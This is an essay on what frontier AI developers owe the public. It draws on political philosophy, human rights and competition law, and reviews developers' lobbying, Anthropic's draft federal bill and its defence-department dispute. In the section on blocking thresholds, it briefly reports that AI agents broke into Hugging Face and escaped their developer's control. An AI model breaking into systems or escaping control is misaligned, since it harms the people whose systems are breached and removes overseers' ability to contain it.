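Under what the political philosopher David Miller calls the capacity principle, people should be responsible for putting a bad situation right according to their ability to do so. He starts from the claim, quoted by Thom Brooks, that it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when somebody could relieve it. If that's right, we have to make someone responsible, and there isn't much point in choosing someone who can't help.

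Miller doesn't think the principle is enough by itself, because "capacity" mixes up how effective someone would be with how great a burden helping would be for them. The strongest swimmer may be afraid of the water, while someone slightly weaker doesn't mind it. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog post, disputes this. It describes two people who could save the child equally well, one in a swimsuit and the other in work clothes that the water will ruin, and argues that their duties are equally strong. That seems right when only clothes are at stake, but it is much less convincing if one of them would lose an arm.

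The difference matters when we compare AI companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, makes most of its money from advertising, so it could delay a model without risking the company's survival. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little except AI. If obligations depend on how much a company would have to sacrifice, Google and Meta owe more than Anthropic does, although Anthropic makes the stronger claim to be responsible. If they depend only on how effectively a company can help, Anthropic may owe more in areas such as alignment research, where it already has the people and experience. Apple and many governments could also do a lot for AI safety, so the capacity principle would apply to them even if they don't train frontier models.

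The principle also ignores how people came to have their abilities and who caused the trouble. Suppose one developer spends heavily on security, while its rival neglects it and has its model stolen. The careful developer may be best able to limit the damage, but making it bear the whole burden would be unfair. Miller therefore treats capacity as one of several connections that can make someone responsible. Others include causing the harm, being to blame for it, and belonging to the same community as the people who suffer.

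In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks objects that Miller's theory could still let states that cause suffering elsewhere escape the duty to relieve it. One solution is to separate who should act first from who should pay in the end. The best swimmer should save the child, and whoever pushed the child in should pay for the swimmer's ruined clothes. Similarly, the careful developer should help to contain the stolen model and then charge its rival for the cost, though it might have trouble collecting if the rival went bankrupt.

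Iris Marion Young, another political philosopher, studied harms that have no single culprit. Her main example was the clothing industry, where many contractors stand between an American shop and the overseas sweatshop that made the shirt it sells. Most people in the chain follow the normal rules of business, and most are under pressure from competitors. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) argues that everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mainly about the future, and they can fulfill it only by acting together.

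People involved in a harmful process don't all have the same responsibility to change it. Young (2006) gave four parameters for working out what each person should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. People with more power over the process should do more to change it. So should people who benefit from it, since they can usually change their habits without serious hardship. People with an interest in changing it, including its victims, share the responsibility because they know most about the harm and have the strongest motive to end it. Finally, people who already belong to an organisation that can act, such as a union or a church, should use it.

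The race between AI developers is fairly similar. Companies follow normal commercial rules, each feels pressure from the others, and the result could harm everyone. Frontier developers have a great deal of power over the race, and their staff and investors are among its main beneficiaries. These people also have an interest in ending it, since they would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else. The developers could act together through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. They score highly on all four parameters, which is unusual because most people who would like a slower race have a strong interest in it but hardly any power.

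Young's theory also applies to the earlier example of two careful companies that race because each fears the other. On her view, each company is obliged to try to organise an agreement, but not to slow down on its own.

Critics often complain that Young's theory is too gentle. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that it plays down the culpability of the American people, who re-elected George W. Bush and so continued the war in Iraq. The complaint is more serious for AI than for clothes, because millions of people buy shirts, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each decides how fast to go. Young did leave room for blame. She thought factory managers who hire thugs to beat workers are guilty of crimes, and that other people's share of responsibility doesn't reduce the managers' guilt. But a developer could easily adopt her account of shared structures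 without the part about guilt.

### Leverage over what others do

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are an international standard on how businesses should use their influence, though they aren't legally binding. Under these principles, a company of any size should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses. It should also try to prevent abuses that its business relationships link directly to its products or services, even if it didn't contribute to them.

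The company's response to such a link should depend partly on its leverage over whoever is doing the harm. If it has leverage, it should use it, and if not, it should look for ways to get some, such as working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after thinking about whether leaving would make things worse.

Suppose a government uses a developer's model to find peaceful critics, then arrests them. The developer is connected to the arrests through its product, even though it didn't make them. The developer should use its contract to make the government stop, and if it can't, it should think about cancelling the contract.

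John Ruggie, the political scientist who wrote the principles, refused to make leverage a source of duties by itself. In a 2008 report to the council, he rejected the idea that a company is responsible for abuses whenever it could influence the abuser. Large companies can influence many people whose conduct has nothing to do with them, and being able to do something doesn't always mean that you ought to. He also worried that a government might neglect its duties in the hope that a company would take them over, and that a company might avoid responsibility by denying that it had any influence.

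Rival AI companies usually aren't business partners, so under Ruggie's approach Anthropic has no duty to make OpenAI more careful, even if it easily could. Pursuing a race to the top would be voluntary and go beyond Anthropic's duties.

Stepan Wood, a Canadian law professor, replied to Ruggie in "The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility" (2012). He agreed that influence alone isn't enough to create a duty, but thought that it can under four conditions, even for a company that didn't contribute to the harm. The company must have a morally significant connection to the victims or to the people harming them, it must be able to make an appreciable difference, it must be able to do so at modest cost, and the threat to human rights must be substantial.

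The threat from AI is substantial by the insiders' own estimates. Rivals in a race also seem to have a significant connection, because each makes the others hurry. OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, which suggests that a developer can sometimes make a difference to what a rival promises, if not yet to what it does. Publishing a safety technique or sharing a test for dangerous capabilities is usually a small sacrifice, while giving up a lead of several months is a large one. So Wood's argument can support a duty to share most safety work, but not a duty to fall behind.

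Ruggie's worry about governments still applies. If lawmakers believe the most careful developer will keep the others in line, they may see less need for a law, and they would be relying on a company that can change its mind.

### Laws that expect more of bigger companies

The idea that power brings extra duties has been part of European competition law for decades. In 1981 the European Commission found that Michelin's Dutch subsidiary had abused its dominance of the market for replacement lorry and bus tyres, mainly by giving dealers discounts that made it hard for them to buy from anyone else. The European Court of Justice reduced the fine in 1983 but upheld much of the decision. The Court explained that calling a company dominant isn't an accusation, but that a dominant company has a "special responsibility", whatever the reasons for its dominance, not to let its conduct damage genuine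 competition. A discount that is legal for a small tyre company can therefore be illegal for a dominant one.

Recent AI laws also base a company's duties on its size, measured by revenue or by the number of calculations used to train a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set the training threshold at 10^26 calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that.

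| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish basic information about each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk |
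| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure |

Illinois's SB 315 also distinguishes developers by size. Under the EU law, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its developer can try to show that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough. These EU duties have applied since August 2025. Developers of all general-purpose models, including smaller ones, have lighter duties, such as documenting how the model works and summarising its training data.

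The two kinds of threshold have different justifications. Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be, while revenue indicates whether a company can afford compliance officers. Suppose two Californian developers train identical models, and one has revenue of $600 million and the other $400 million. Only the first must publish a safety framework, although the models are equally dangerous. That makes sense under the capacity principle but not under a limit on risk. Computing thresholds can also miss capable models, because distillation can produce them with much less computing power than training from scratch.

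These laws are good evidence that legislators accept that bigger companies have greater duties. But they mostly require those companies to take care and disclose their activities. None of them requires a developer to help its rivals, share its research, or use its access to ministers for the public good. Michelin had to avoid damaging competition, but it didn't have to help its competitors. The laws therefore support the claim that a powerful developer must be more careful than a weak one, but give little support to the claim that it must do more good. Companies lobbied legislators about several of these laws, so the exact numbers are partly the result of bargaining.

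### Whether the demands ever stop

Once a company accepts that its resources create duties, it may be hard to say when it has done enough. It could always hire another safety researcher or delay a model for another month. Philosophers have argued about this since 1972, when Peter Singer proposed that people should keep giving to relieve suffering until giving more would mean sacrificing something comparably important. Critics thought this demanded far too much.

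Lichtenberg, in *Oughts and Cans*, agrees that duty may be the wrong language for what well-off people should do about global poverty, but she still thinks reducing it is morally imperative. She wants institutions to change the circumstances in which people act, so that less depends on individual heroism. For AI, that would mean laws that make every developer pay for safety, rather than relying on some to do so voluntarily.

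The demandingness objection is weaker for companies than for people. A person may want to spend some of their only life on pursuits like learning the piano, whereas a company doesn't suffer when it earns less, though its staff and shareholders may. Pummer distinguishes sacrifices of well-being from sacrifices that affect only someone's projects. He suspects that people should accept a moderate extra sacrifice to do much more good if it affects only their projects, but is less sure if it affects their well-being. A company has projects but no well-being of its own, so on this view it has less justification than a person for refusing.

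Pummer would also make exceptions for people who are very badly off or who have already made very large sacrifices to do good. A developer might claim the second exception. Anthropic, for example, says it gave up much of its lead by holding back its Mythos-class models. But the exception is for people whose total sacrifices are very large, and a company that made one sacrifice may still have gained enormously overall.

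Some rules set a moderate limit on what is owed. Wood asks for only modest costs, and the British safety regulator lets companies stop when the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. But when the danger is extinction, the regulator's rule would require companies to spend a great deal. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so even if we valued a life at only $1,000, avoiding it would be worth $80 billion.

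So the objection is partly right. If the insiders' estimates of the danger are anywhere near correct, a moderate-sounding rule can require a developer to spend almost everything it has. The main remaining limit is that the company must survive as a developer, since a bankrupt one can't do the good it hoped to do. But companies have an incentive to claim they have reached this limit when they haven't. A developer would be more believable if it wrote down its limits before it had a reason to want different ones, as Saunders suggests for decisions about racing.

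### What managers owe to shareholders

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers who spend a company's money on social causes are spending other people's money. Shareholders could donate it themselves if they wanted to. An AI executive who delays a profitable model to improve safety may seem to be spending shareholders' money in the same way.

Friedman's argument is a weak excuse for endangering people. Shareholders had no right to impose a serious risk on the town beside the plant, and hiring a manager doesn't give them that right. The argument works better against duties to do good, such as sharing research that would help a rival. Sharing it might be generous, but the shareholders may not have agreed to it.

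Some developers have told their investors to expect spending on safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business took the same legal form in October 2025. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission when they decide questions of safety and security. Someone who buys shares in either company can't reasonably complain that it spends money on safety. Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, but their directors still have wide discretion to decide what is good for the company in the long run, and a catastrophe would be bad for shareholders too.

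### Whether a high bar keeps careful people out

If people criticise a developer for every improvement it doesn't make, careful founders might decide that the industry isn't worth the trouble. Pummer faced the same worry about charity, that readers who learn it is wrong to give to an inefficient charity will keep their money to avoid doing wrong. He replied that this wouldn't make his view false, and he doubted that many readers would react that way. Even if they did, a few people who switched to much better charities could make up for many who stopped giving.

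The same calculation applies to AI, using the invented numbers from earlier. The risk of catastrophe was 19 percent with the company as it was, 14 percent if it behaved as well as it could, and 20 percent if a rival replaced it. Suppose that harsh criticism will make the company either improve or leave. If the probability that it improves is p, the expected risk is 20 − 6p percent, which is below 19 percent when p is above 1/6. So criticising the company would be worthwhile even if it were four times as likely to leave as to improve. If a rival would fill only part of the gap and the risk without the company were 18 percent, either response would lower the risk.

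The calculation assumes that only the company hears the criticism. In practice, prospective founders hear it too, and it will mostly deter those who care about morality, while careless ones start their companies anyway. This is a good reason to write the most important requirements into law, so that careless founders have to meet them too. It is a weaker reason to criticize existing developers less, since they have already entered the field and have billions of dollars in incentives to stay. The comment under Tyre's post also implies that some people should be deterred, because someone who would run a frontier developer no better than the average founder probably shouldn't start one.

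### Whether good use of power justifies getting more

If a developer with a lot of influence can do a lot of good, then one that takes its duties seriously might see all this as a reason to seek more influence.

In *Puzzling Conditional Obligations* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell contrasts keeping promises with giving to charity. Keeping a promise needn't be better than never having made one, so the duty to keep promises gives you no reason to make them. Giving to charity is different because it is "straightforwardly good" (in the version on Philosophy News). If the rich should give because giving does good, there is just as much reason to become rich in order to give as there is to give once you're rich. Chappell thinks that when we ask what people in a position to do good should do, we should also ask what people who could get into that position should do.

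His argument has awkward implications for critics of AI developers. If Anthropic must use its influence over lawmakers because that would do so much good, then someone without such influence seems to have a reason to acquire it, perhaps by founding another frontier developer. The UN principles include a more limited version of this idea, that companies without leverage should look for ways to increase it.

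But getting rich in order to donate is usually harmless, while gaining influence by building more powerful AI isn't. Building it creates danger and puts pressure on rivals as the company gains influence, while the good may come later or not at all. Whether a company should seek more power therefore depends on the harm done in getting it as well as on what the company could do with it. Some duties of powerful companies are also more like the duty to keep a promise, which gives nobody a reason to make one. For example, a dominant tyre maker has a duty not to damage competition, but that duty gives nobody a reason to become a dominant tyre maker.

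Companies can also use power well by giving some of it away. A developer could support a law letting a regulator stop it from training its next model, or give outsiders real authority over its releases. It would then have less power to do good later, but the public would rely less on its intentions.

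## Using influence on laws, governments and critics

A developer uses its influence well when its actions serve the public by standards that outsiders can check, and when it keeps this up even if doing so hurts its own interests. The second condition matters because a company's interests often coincide with the public's. If a developer already publishes its safety tests, a law that makes every developer publish them requires almost nothing new of it and may embarrass a rival. Supporting the law is still good, but it doesn't show how the company would behave if the public needed something it didn't want to give.

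The economist Bruce Yandle made a similar point in 1983 with a story about bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' motives didn't make the bans a bad idea, but nobody would have praised the bootleggers for supporting them.

Gaining power in order to do good later doesn't count as good use either, because outsiders have to take the company's word about how it will use that power. The best evidence of good use is public support for a particular bill that would work against the company's interests, while the bill could still fail.

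### The record on state laws

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of how AI developers would use their influence on laws. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, and let the state sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate AI instead, although Congress wasn't close to passing a comparable law. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

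In July, Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they narrowed it. It mainly wanted to stop the state from punishing a developer for poor precautions unless they had caused a disaster or were about to. The legislature made many of the changes, and in August Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. That was more support than OpenAI, Google or Meta gave, but it came only after Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill. A reasonable argument for the changes was that regulators might have required the wrong precautions while the science was young. But the changes also reduced Anthropic's legal exposure, so its request for them is poor evidence of its motives either way.

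Anthropic did better with SB 53, the transparency law that replaced it. The company endorsed the bill in September 2025, about three weeks before Newsom signed it. It still preferred federal rules but said that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The month before, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or an agreement with a federal agency, which would have left California with less to enforce. Anthropic's endorsement was useful but took little sacrifice, because the company already did most of what SB 53 requires.

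Anthropic's record in New York is weaker. When the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no position on it but criticised it as too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it then, but their support could no longer affect whether it passed.

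In 2023, Mistral lobbied against binding duties for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, with help from a former French digital minister. It later signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Chinese developers' dealings with their own government are mostly hidden, so outsiders cannot judge them in the same way.

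### Federal pre-emption and campaign money

A federal law could override all these state laws, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years without creating any federal rules to replace state ones. Amodei opposed this in the New York Times. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* quotes him calling the proposed moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" and asking for a federal transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. This is one of the clearest cases of Anthropic using its influence well, because the company gave up a chance to escape state laws and annoyed an administration that could hurt it.

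The White House kept trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 his administration proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". Only Congress could reliably override state laws, however. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, replied that the president has no authority to eliminate them.

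When Congress pre-empts state laws, it usually sets federal rules in return and acts with support from both parties, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found. Pre-emption is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft law that would have put binding duties on large developers and, for three years, stopped states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two software and technology trade groups among the draft's supporters, and consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, among the critics of its pre-emption clause.

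Developers do some of their lobbying through trade groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, has claimed that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the association's own economist expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that no independent estimate supports it.

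Some of the most effective lobbying may leave no written record. In May 2026 the White House reportedly shelved a draft executive order that included 90-day government reviews of new models after Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lobbied against it (aicentral, in *Free to Build*). In June Trump signed an order under which the government only asks developers for up to 30 days of early access, and they can refuse.

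People connected to the developers also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the main funders of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state rules. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta put $65 million into politics and then took back $25 million, according to a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

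Anthropic's donation helped candidates who might pass laws that constrain the company, which is better than paying to defeat those candidates. But a donation also makes the people who will write those laws grateful to the donor, and donors often get a say in the details.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress shouldn't pre-empt state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework Anthropic was proposing. Amodei admitted in an essay that safety advocates, including his own company, had asked for measures such as transparency laws because nothing stronger had seemed possible. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he now wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wanted the government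 to be able to block dangerous models.

In October Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators registered with the department would regularly assess developers. Developers could pay these evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

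Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon, or the model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could halt a model on its own. The bill would also have overridden state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

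Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July.

| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The government can impose emergency restrictions for imminent catastrophic risk, with limited court review | A judge must approve, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Auditors | The Commerce Department licenses those that assess the very largest developers | Auditors register with the department but need no licence |
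| State laws | Bars new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Overrides state rules in the same areas |

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, gave Anthropic some credit and thought other leading developers had done less. He liked the continuing role for auditors and their better access to information. But he said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to make detailed rules, even though political support for safety had grown since July. He was also surprised that auditors wouldn't need a licence. He expected unlicensed auditors to compete for developers' business by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

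Nathan Calvin, whose view Mowshowitz reprints with the others in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was much angrier. He thought the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. He read it as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to protect their residents, so only the federal government could suspend one. The head of the agency would then have to explain in detail why nothing less than a suspension would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Bores added that the bill was weaker than Anthropic's own June framework, so under the condition Anthropic had stated, it shouldn't have overridden any state law.

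Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered these complaints in a post that Mowshowitz examined point by point. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. Some ideas, such as Amodei's proposals for slowing down, were too new to put into legal language. The draft let states keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. He promised to revise it to make clear that states would also keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

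He said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly to block a model in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces, but also wanted to guard against abuse. Mowshowitz thought this was a bad comparison, because a court can reasonably weigh the danger to a factory's workers against the cost of closing it, whereas some AI disasters would be impossible to undo. He thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

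The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion come directly from California law, as Cimino said, but SB 53 uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and report, and gives nobody the power to block a model. The same thresholds are much more lenient when they must be met before a model can be stopped. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July don't seem to have come close to them, though by Cimino's account the draft would at least have required OpenAI to report that the agents had escaped. He also pointed out that a court could halt a model that a developer was using only internally, which Mowshowitz accepted as a big improvement on earlier proposals.

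Much of this is a fair defence of an unfinished draft. But people usually open negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get, and Anthropic asked for less than what it had called the minimum in June. A congressional office that started from the draft would probably have ended up with something weaker still. The pre-emption and the high bar for blocking models also benefited Anthropic, so proposing them was closer to lobbying for rules that suit the company than to the support for costly rules it claims to offer.

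### Amodei's principles and OpenAI's proposals

On 30 November Amodei proposed something much stronger. He wanted federal legislation to have at least five elements, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally, as well as before they release them.
2. Independent testers examine the models, and the government can block those it considers unsafe.
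3. Every company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
5. Developers have to meet safety thresholds before they can advance their models' capabilities further.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement by giving people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Anthropic has begun with a shorter period of 14 days, during which it keeps a new frontier model out of capabilities research (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

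Amodei also changed his company's position on the states. He wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also wrote that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. He was less sure that the risk assessments would achieve much, because a developer could write whatever satisfied the law. When SB 53 required a safety framework, Anthropic wrote one that was separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

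Other critics said the principles don't go far enough. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that they would still let the industry get close to full recursive self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that regulators can't reliably tell which models will be dangerous, so companies might carry on as before with official approval. Representative Greg Casar has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence outright.

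Bullock called the essay very good but said that Anthropic now had to be judged by its actions. He wrote that it had used its influence in Congress to support only one federal bill, which did none of the sensible things in the essay. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong legislation. As an easy way to prove him wrong, he suggested that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his five principles as possible one of his top priorities, so Bullock's prediction may soon be tested.

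The timing makes the essay weaker evidence than it would have been in September. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and on 19 November Trahan said she would rewrite the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws survive. A federal ceiling on state laws was therefore already unlikely when Amodei opposed one. Trump still opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Until that looks possible, a developer can praise a strict law with little risk of having to obey it. It would risk more by supporting the parts that could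 pass now, such as a rule that companies must secure their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) before training more powerful models.

In its own blueprint, published in June 2026, OpenAI called for strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, and having it also measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also wanted evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, and a government plan for resilience against biological and cyber threats. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an outside reviewer examined what it would take to make the blueprint work. The reviewer found that the duties it appears to simply list must be carried out in sequence, and that some can't happen until the government has done things OpenAI doesn't mention.

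*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, published in amuse, reports that by September OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act. If those provisions included its emergency powers or its licensed auditors, OpenAI was supporting something stricter than Anthropic's draft a month before that draft leaked. That would count against the assumption that Anthropic always has the more responsible policy team, though Brockman's political committee makes it hard to tell what OpenAI's leaders want overall.

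### The dispute with the defence department

Anthropic's most expensive stand was its refusal to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 it gave Anthropic a deadline to drop the two exceptions, and Anthropic kept them. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military.

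OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, though OpenAI said it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. After an outcry, OpenAI added more explicit wording about surveillance. xAI had already accepted the department's terms.

Requiring that AI be used lawfully only weakly limits surveillance, because American agencies can legally buy a great deal of data about people's movements and habits. Until recently they couldn't have read it all, but AI makes that possible. Amodei said current AI wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but he didn't say such weapons were always wrong.

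The department's best argument is that elected governments should decide how to defend the country. A private company with a veto over lawful military operations would be alarming, whatever its values. But Anthropic only declined to supply its own product for two purposes, which left the government free to buy from another company, as it did. The government's punishment of Anthropic also went well beyond ending a contract.

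This comes as close as anything in Anthropic's record to a good use of influence. Outsiders could check the two conditions, the conditions protected people who weren't Anthropic's customers, and the company kept to them when doing so hurt it. The stand is weaker evidence of how Anthropic handles the dangers of its own models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, which covered the dispute, also reported that Anthropic had removed a core safety commitment.

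Anthropic sued in March, claiming that the government was retaliating against it for protected speech. Mowshowitz, in *AI #159*, thought the law and the facts favored Anthropic but expected the case to take a while. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the matter. Although neither ruling settled the case, relations improved that spring, partly because Anthropic's Mythos model impressed the government. Mowshowitz, in *AI #165*, thought the two sides were on track to get along again.

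The brief thaw ended when the government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5, within days of its public release on 9 June (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*). Anthropic suspended two models on 12 June because of export controls and restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The government also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*).

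These events offer the most sympathetic explanation of Anthropic's draft bill. Bullock acknowledged that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse the FRONTIER Act's shutdown and rulemaking powers more easily than its other provisions. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic admits it is doing something extremely dangerous, but is more terrified of an executive branch that could stop it quickly and for little reason. That fear has a basis in what happened in the first half of 2026.

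It still doesn't justify the draft. Cimino said the bill wouldn't replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. Fable 5's users lost access to it because of export controls. If he's right, the bill would have made it hard to stop a model through an open legal process, while still letting officials improvise with export controls. A law that let officials act quickly but required them to defend their decision in court within days would have protected Anthropic better. This is roughly what Mowshowitz wants.

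### Philanthropy and the independence of critics

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and many of its employees have promised shares to charity. The company has also contributed 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei included this contribution in a list of costly choices.

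The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, received a stake of about 26 percent when the company restructured in October 2025. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion, and the foundation said it would spend $25 billion, initially on health and on making society more resilient to AI. Both sums are far larger than the funding available for AI safety research so far.

Gifts of an AI developer's shares could do an enormous amount of good, but they also give the recipients a financial interest in the developer's success. If a fund keeps $50 billion in the developer's stock, a pause in AI development that cuts the share price by 30 percent would cost the fund $15 billion. Its managers might sincerely support the pause anyway, but it would be better to sell most of the shares early to reduce the temptation to oppose it.

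"Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public", in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, claims that dependence on Anthropic money mutes criticism of the company. This is plausible. Two of Anthropic's early investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have also been among the biggest funders of AI safety work. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, hundreds of its staff could become major donors as well. Hoping for a future grant is enough to make people soften a report, even if their organisation hasn't received any of this money.

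The public record also contains evidence against the claim. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to ban superintelligence. He has also donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president, Nate Soares, wants AI development to stop. Soares complained that Anthropic's draft bill would make it even harder for a court to block an AI that threatened all humanity. Safety advocates generally attacked the draft within days, much more harshly than they had attacked some worse proposals from other companies.

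However, people who kept quiet left no record, so a list of outspoken critics can't rule out that the money has silenced others. Comparing what funded and unfunded groups said about the same event would be more informative, but nobody seems to have done this systematically. The Center for AI Safety isn't a neutral observer either, since its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI. So the claim is probably right that the money gives people an incentive to keep quiet, but there is little evidence of how much criticism it has prevented. Organisations can protect themselves by publishing who funds them and refusing money from companies they assess. METR, which tests frontier models, doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations.

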